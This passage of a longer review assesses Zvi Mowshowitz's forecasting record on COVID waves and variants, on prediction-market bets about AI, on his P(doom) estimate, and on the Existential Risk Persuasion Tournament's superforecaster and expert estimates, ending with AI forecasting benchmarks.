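Reporting delays caused some of his misses. In the summer of 2021 he forgot the July 4 holiday was coming, and called his forecast of deaths "dumb". During the vaccination campaign he was more often too pessimistic. In *Covid 2/18* (2021) he wrote that infections and deaths were falling much faster than anticipated. In *Covid 5/13* (2021) he checked a forecast that positivity would fall by 0.4 points to 3.5% and deaths by 7%, and again things had improved faster than he expected. He also wrote in that post that fully vaccinated people could safely return to normal life, and that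 his COVID column might start winding down. His forecasts for the end of that year were too optimistic.

### The strain from England

On December 24, 2020, Mowshowitz warned that a new strain spreading in southern England could cause a fourth American wave, probably peaking between March and May. British estimates put the strain at about 65% more infectious than older ones. He assumed that one infection leads to the next in about five days. If older strains were holding steady, each round of infections from the new one would be 1.65 times as large as the last, so its cases would double about every week. He thought vaccination couldn't reverse the spread before May, about twenty weeks away, which at that rate was enough time for one case to grow to about a million.

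Mowshowitz gave a 70% chance that the reports about the strain were largely correct, and the same chance that it was infectious enough for the whole scenario to play out in America before enough people had been vaccinated. The equal probabilities imply that he thought the wave was almost certain if the reports were right.

The strain, later named Alpha, did spread faster and became the most common one in the United States, but daily cases that spring stayed at a quarter or a fifth of their winter level. In July 2021 Mowshowitz added a note at the top of the post saying that the wave he predicted had not come. By then the Delta variant was spreading, and he wrote that a Delta wave wouldn't vindicate him because he had made the prediction with only Alpha in mind.

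In the same post, he considered the forces that ended up preventing the wave, but judged that they would delay the new strain by a few weeks at most. He calculated that new infections were adding enough immunity to cut the spread of the virus by 1.6% a week, and he expected people to become more careful as things got worse. One reader objected that he should first have forecast what would happen without the new strain. The reader thought the country would be close to herd immunity by May or June anyway, so a strain that only became dominant around then could not make such a large difference.

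### April 2021

Four months later Mowshowitz made the opposite mistake. Vaccinations were going well when he traded against Alexander's probabilities for 2021, and he expected the American epidemic to be nearly over by December. The table lists the COVID questions on which he moved furthest from Alexander, plus the one about new variants.

| By the end of 2021 | Alexander | Mowshowitz | Happened? |
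|---|---|---|---|
| US averages under 10,000 cases a day in December | 30% | 70% | No |
| India's official case count passes the US's | 50% | 80% | No |
| Most people in Alexander's grocery store are unmasked | 60% | 75% | No |
| A treatment not yet in use becomes the first choice | 40% | 25% | Yes |
| No existing vaccine is over 50% effective against some new variant | 40% | 25% | Yes (disputed) |
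| A new variant exceeds a quarter of cases | 50% | 60% | Yes |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the first. Even if cases were certain to fall below 10,000 a day without a new variant, that would account for only 40 of the 70 percentage points. The other 30 have to come from the 60% of futures in which a new variant takes off, so Mowshowitz would need to think there was a 50% chance of fewer than 10,000 cases even then. If he was less than certain that cases would fall that far without a new variant, he would need to put the chance with one above 50%.

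The two numbers aren't strictly contradictory. A variant can make up most of a small number of cases, and Alpha had taken over that spring without causing a national wave as large as the winter's. But a variant usually gains ground by spreading faster or evading immunity, and either makes it harder to keep cases low. In his review, Mowshowitz said he should have put the chance of fewer than 10,000 cases at 40% to 50%. With a 60% chance of a new variant and a 90% chance of staying below 10,000 cases without one, the midpoint of that range, 45%, implies only a 15% chance of staying below 10,000 if the variant arrives.

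Delta and then Omicron caused several of his forecasts to fail together. American cases in December averaged more than ten times the threshold, India's official count stayed below the American one, and shoppers in Berkeley kept their masks on. If those three forecasts had been independent, his chance of getting all three wrong would have been 1.5%. But they were closer to one large bet than to three separate ones, because they all depended on the American epidemic winding down, and he himself had given a 60% chance to the kind of event that could prevent that.

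The same oversight led Mowshowitz to misjudge a question about Google. Alexander gave a 20% chance that the company would still widely allow remote work at the end of the year. Mowshowitz first raised this to 30%, then cut it to 10% when a reader pointed out that Google had announced a partial return to the office. He didn't go lower because a new strain might force a delay. Google soon relaxed its plans, and Alexander counted the question as a yes.

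Some of the misses had other causes. Mowshowitz bought the India question to 80% "before I even start thinking", and readers pointed out that India was far behind in total cases. He wasn't too upset about losing the question on a new treatment, because regulators approved the pill Paxlovid only days before the end of the year. He also disputed the ruling on vaccines, because a booster brought protection against Omicron back above 50%.

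If his trading limits are taken as probabilities and Alexander's rulings are accepted, Mowshowitz's average Brier score on the ten COVID questions is 0.34, worse than he would have done by always saying 50%. Alexander's is 0.21. Mowshowitz called his COVID answers a "correlated disaster" and thought they were probably his worst substantial COVID predictions of the pandemic. He believed he had reacted well to new variants once they appeared, but had not thought through beforehand what they would mean.

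Omicron appeared in November 2021. In July, a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *Covid 7/15* had estimated the chance of another very bad variant that year from the number of infections it had taken to produce Alpha and Delta, and wasn't sure about going above 40%.

### Omicron

Mowshowitz's first Omicron forecast was good. In late November 2021, when little was known outside southern Africa, he gave a 70% chance that it would displace Delta. A reader thought this was overconfident, because Gamma, Lambda, Mu and other variants had each dominated some country without becoming dominant worldwide. The reader put the chance at about 50% and offered a bet in which Mowshowitz would risk $200 to win $100 if Omicron made up more than half of American samples by March 1. Mowshowitz needed a two-in-three chance of winning to break even, so he declined. Omicron passed the halfway mark before the end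 of December, so he would have won.

Three days after that first forecast, in *Omicron Variant Post #2* (2021), he explained how he was updating. The worse Omicron was, the sooner bad news would arrive, so he expected a certain amount of it each day and treated anything less as good news. By December, Alexander was telling his readers in *Open Thread 203* (2021) to expect a sudden wave that would peak in January, which it did, and referring them to Mowshowitz for the details.

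Mowshowitz gave a 70% chance that Omicron would sweep through the United States by March 1, 2022, producing herd immunity and something like the end of the pandemic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the chance at 50% and proposed a bet. Karnofsky's *Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (2021) argues that simple epidemic models had repeatedly predicted one huge final wave that never came. Mowshowitz agreed about the past but thought the forces behind this wave were much stronger, too strong for changes in behavior to overcome.

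Mowshowitz bet at 60% that at least three quarters of American COVID cases between January 2022 and February 2023 would fall in the first two months. He would win $40 if they did and pay $60 otherwise. The bet was off if a strain that came after Omicron changed the outcome.

These terms were much stricter than the idea behind them. Mowshowitz would win only if the twelve months after February had at most a third as many cases as January and February. He could lose even if a huge wave was followed by a quick drop. Another forecaster gave him about a 5% chance on the numbers alone, raised it to 20% out of respect for his judgment, and suspected that Mowshowitz had applied his 70% to the bet without working out what the exact terms required. In mid-July the country was recording 770,000 cases a week, and he conceded that year. Metaculus' *Will Holden win his Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (2022)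 resolved yes, with its 136 forecasters at 98%.

He also repeated the pattern of April 2021. Early in 2022, with the bet still running, he held at 60% that another new variant would exceed a quarter of cases that year, reasoning that there had been three in two years.

Mowshowitz later wrote that the outcome had depended heavily on what counts as Omicron, since its descendants kept case numbers up. The forecaster who had doubted him disagreed, and the terms of the bet support the doubter, because counting those descendants as new strains could at best have made the bet a draw.

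## Odds on AI, and the dispute with superforecasters

Mowshowitz's AI forecasts on Alexander's yearly lists are the easiest to score, because each question had a market price and a final ruling. His estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe is harder to score because it has neither.

### AI questions with a result

In 2023 he traded on five AI questions that had a result by the time he reviewed the year.

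| Question for 2023 | First bet | Price after it | Happened? | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft go ahead with a promised release | M500 on yes | 91% | Yes | +M58 |
| AI generates videos at least ten seconds long | M1,000 on yes | 85% | Yes | +M200 |
| Self-driving cars run in rush-hour traffic | M250 on no | 21% | No | +M73 |
| AI achieves a coding feat that a major news outlet reports | M100 on yes | 42% | No | −M74 |
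| A deepfake (an AI-made fake recording) does real damage | M200 on no | 39% | Yes | −M153 |

He finished M104 ahead, about 3% of what he won on all his markets that year. Five questions are too few to show whether he has an edge on AI.

The first question came up just after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had embarrassed the company with erratic answers. Mowshowitz bet that this wouldn't cause any delay, because he thought neither company cared enough about safety to wait. On the video question, he and Metaculus both put the chance in the low 90s. He reasoned that the clips only had to be ten seconds long and didn't have to be good. He found the clips that appeared "rather useless", but they counted. He had given the coding feat at least a 50% chance and later said he was clearly wrong. He was less willing to concede the deepfake question, because he couldn't tell which case had counted or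 who had been harmed.

A sixth bet depended on how strictly Edwin Chen would judge another bet. Alexander had bet that image generators would soon be able to draw what complicated prompts asked for, and he announced that he had won. Chen published a post disagreeing. Mowshowitz agreed with Chen on one narrow point, that a raven on someone's head is not a raven on their shoulder. He also noted that Chen seemed to want pictures from which a person could work out the prompt, a much stricter standard than matching the description. He bet M270 on no, at about 71%. A year later he tried the five prompts on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, making two images for each, and got one clear success and one arguable one. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) resolved no when its forecasters gave yes a 90% chance. Mowshowitz had expected the next version of Midjourney,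 a rival generator, to manage the prompts, so he was right mainly about how strictly Chen would judge the images.

Alexander's 2024 list had three AI questions. Mowshowitz gave a 10% chance that an AI would win a coding contest, against a market price of 16%. AI could already beat about 85% of human contestants, but he thought it would need more than a year to beat them all. He gave a 35% chance that OpenAI would publish a description of Q*, a rumored research breakthrough, then lowered it to 26% when he saw that the market was at 26%. Neither forecast is much evidence of his skill. Even if no AI won the contest, his Brier score on that question would beat the market's by less than 0.02, and on the Q* question he matched the market.

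The third question was whether Ilya Sutskever would still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team at the end of the year. Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November. Mowshowitz guessed that Sutskever would want to stay and put the probability at 60%, the same as the market. Sutskever left in May, and Mowshowitz discussed the departure as a guest on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*.

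He declined some other AI bets because it was unclear what would settle them. The hosts of the podcast Hard Fork predicted that the 2024 election would be full of AI-made media and that it mostly wouldn't matter. Mowshowitz was confident about the second claim, but he didn't bet because he expected to disagree with the host who would decide how much counted as "full".

### Betting on doom

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Mowshowitz reportedly put his at 60% in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee. People define the term differently, and many give no end date, so two people with the same number may still disagree considerably.

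The winner of a bet on doom couldn't collect, as with a bet on nuclear war. A pessimist could instead take the money first and pay it back only if the world survives. Someone who puts doom at 60% should be willing to take $1 now and repay up to $2.50 plus ordinary interest, because they see only a 40% chance of having to repay. Over thirty years, though, that adds just 3% a year. Lenders already charge that much for the ordinary risk of default, so one could infer little about the odds of doom from the price of such a bet.

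Skeptics also argue that worried people don't invest as if they were worried. In July 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen was discussing how AI would affect interest rates, Mowshowitz addressed the claim that people's portfolios prove nobody really believes in extinction risk. He answered that those who expected AI to have a large impact, "with or without doom", were doing very well on their technology shares. That is a reasonable answer to the demand that pessimists bet against the stock market. If AI raises profits until shortly before a disaster, someone betting on a falling market loses money for years and then has no time to spend the winnings.

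The same month, in *AI #21*, one of his weekly roundups, he wrote that share prices did not yet reflect AI. He mocked a Goldman Sachs report for calling a possible 9% boost to American shares "eye-popping", though he accepted its warning that AI could push up interest rates and so hurt the shares that benefit from it. In February, when asked whether the American stock market would end the year higher, he had raised his probability by only one percentage point because of AI, since he couldn't tell whether it would help or hurt established companies. He later said this was wrong. Gains on AI shares support his view that AI matters a great deal, but they are not evidence for the 60%, because an optimist would have bought the same shares.

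*AI #21* also describes how a long comment on Mowshowitz's newsletter lowered his P(doom), though he didn't say by how much. The comment came from Jan Leike, a leader of the Superalignment team, which worked on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Mowshowitz, like nearly everyone he knew, had thought the team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research. Leike explained that such an AI would arrive anyway, and that the team's job was to make it trustworthy enough to use.

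Leike and Mowshowitz still disagreed about how hard this would be. Leike expected a period in which AI systems would be very useful for alignment research while people only had to align something about as smart as themselves. Mowshowitz doubted this because AI is already far better than people at many tasks. An AI that could also do everything a human researcher does would be well above human level overall, so people would already have had to align something smarter than themselves to get it. He also thought that the methods likely to work best on the next generation of models would fail on such an AI. Leike and Sutskever, the team's leaders, left OpenAI in the same month. Their departure was a reason for Mowshowitz to raise his estimate again, if the team's plan had been a reason to lower it.

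He had also listed steps that would improve his opinion of the leading AI companies. He wanted OpenAI to say exactly what would make it stop pushing for more capable models, and Google DeepMind to stop publishing research that makes AI more powerful. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to speak more openly about extinction and call for serious restrictions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

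The best-known evidence against a number like 60% comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on the main threats to humanity. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease and answered dozens of shorter-term questions, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

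| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The institute's research director explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds during four months of argument.

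Mowshowitz's 60% is much further from the experts' 3% than theirs is from the superforecasters' 0.38%. The figures aren't fully comparable, because his is for doom, which can include permanent catastrophes short of extinction and need not come by 2100. Still, someone who ignored the superforecasters and trusted the median expert would be far below 60%.

Mowshowitz concluded that the tournament had failed to produce serious thinking about extinction, and that people should update "essentially not at all" on its numbers. He relied partly on Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who reported that he got little real engagement and that some participants objected that AI might be all hype. Another participant told Mowshowitz that the engagement had been good but had not changed opinions.

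Comments under the institute's announcement suggest that the format was at least partly to blame. Participants argued in written threads, in teams whose members mostly used anonymous usernames. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

His main objection was that the forecasts were inconsistent with each other. Most participants expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, by 2100, and Mowshowitz put their figure at 75%. Yet their forecast of global temperature looked to him the same as it would without AGI, which would mean that such capable machines never designed a better power plant. He called this "a sterile AGI" and compared it to the cartoon *Futurama*, in which robots are as smart as people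 and life goes on much as before. He felt safe ignoring the extinction estimates of anyone who expected such a world.

Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about natural pandemics. Alexander thought the participants' figures were sensible. He reasoned that past centuries suggest about a 20% chance of a catastrophic plague by 2100, and that better medicine justifies lowering it to the experts' 8% or the superforecasters' 4%. Mowshowitz replied that population, travel and technology are changing too fast to assume a steady yearly risk. He added that AI would either help greatly against disease or leave no one alive.

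The objection is reasonable, and Mowshowitz had made a similar mistake in April 2021, when he expected both a new COVID variant and a fading epidemic. But the objection proves less than he claimed, because each median came from a separate question, and together they may not describe any one person's view. The superforecasters also expected AGI late. Their median date for an AI passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, was 2060. AGI that arrives in the 2080s would have little time to change the temperature in 2100, though it could still be dangerous.

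### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Alexander had already noticed in 2023 that some of the tournament's AI forecasts were going wrong. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had cost $63 million, according to a leak. Mowshowitz commented that predictions about the participants' own present had come up "systematically short". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reviewed the 38 questions, out of 172, that had a result. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

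| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in all four cases. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast AI improved in general, and counted as a single result they favor the experts by only about 3 to 1. Either way, Mowshowitz was right that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress.

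Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were right to do so only in AI.

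The institute also compared participants' accuracy with how worried they were about extinction, and all the correlations were close to zero. The accuracy scores combine AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, so the best forecasters of AI in particular may still hold different views. But the result weakens the most common reason for deferring to superforecasters, which is that people who are right about next year are more likely to be right about 2100.

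### The case for the low estimates

That finding counts against Mowshowitz as well. He finished in the top 11% of Alexander's first contest, but nearly all his scored forecasts cover a year or less. He has no more of a record than the superforecasters on questions about the end of the century.

The superforecasters can also point to the institute's review, in which individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Mowshowitz granted that smooth extrapolation is probably a good strategy in general, and much of his own profit has come from betting that nothing dramatic will happen. He makes an exception for AGI because no past trend includes it. Whether to trust the low estimates therefore depends largely on whether a base rate from a world without AGI still applies once AGI exists.

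There are also reasons to discount the experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. One of Alexander's readers compared experts on extinction to stock pickers, who know far more about companies than most people but do no better than chance.

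Another of the institute's measures weakly supports the superforecasters' side. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, but someone can predict the crowd's answers well even when the crowd is wrong. On the other side, one commenter noted that several of the strongest performers in Alexander's contests, including Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters move in the same circles.

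All these numbers may also be less reliable than they look. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

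The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, some of the skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. For those skeptics, at least part of the dispute is about timing.

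More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would embarrass the superforecasters again, but we still wouldn't know whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI models' forecasts of real-world events. When it updated the benchmark, the institute noted that Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Cowen expected one or two. It has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which would make Cowen's guess much closer than Silver's.

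Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving and face new questions. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, repeats the objection and calls for a proper competition. The company has an obvious interest, but the complaint is fair. A reader of the institute's update saw a bias in the other direction, because ForecastBench compares one model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters. That is a real handicap for the model, since taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

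Metaculus also compares AI with human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 general-purpose models were close to the site's crowd forecast but well short of its professional forecasters. Alexander thought the comparison understated AI's ability because it left out systems built specially for forecasting. All these contests use questions that resolve fairly soon, so an AI that won them would have the same kind of short-term record as the superforecasters, and its estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 would be just as hard to check.
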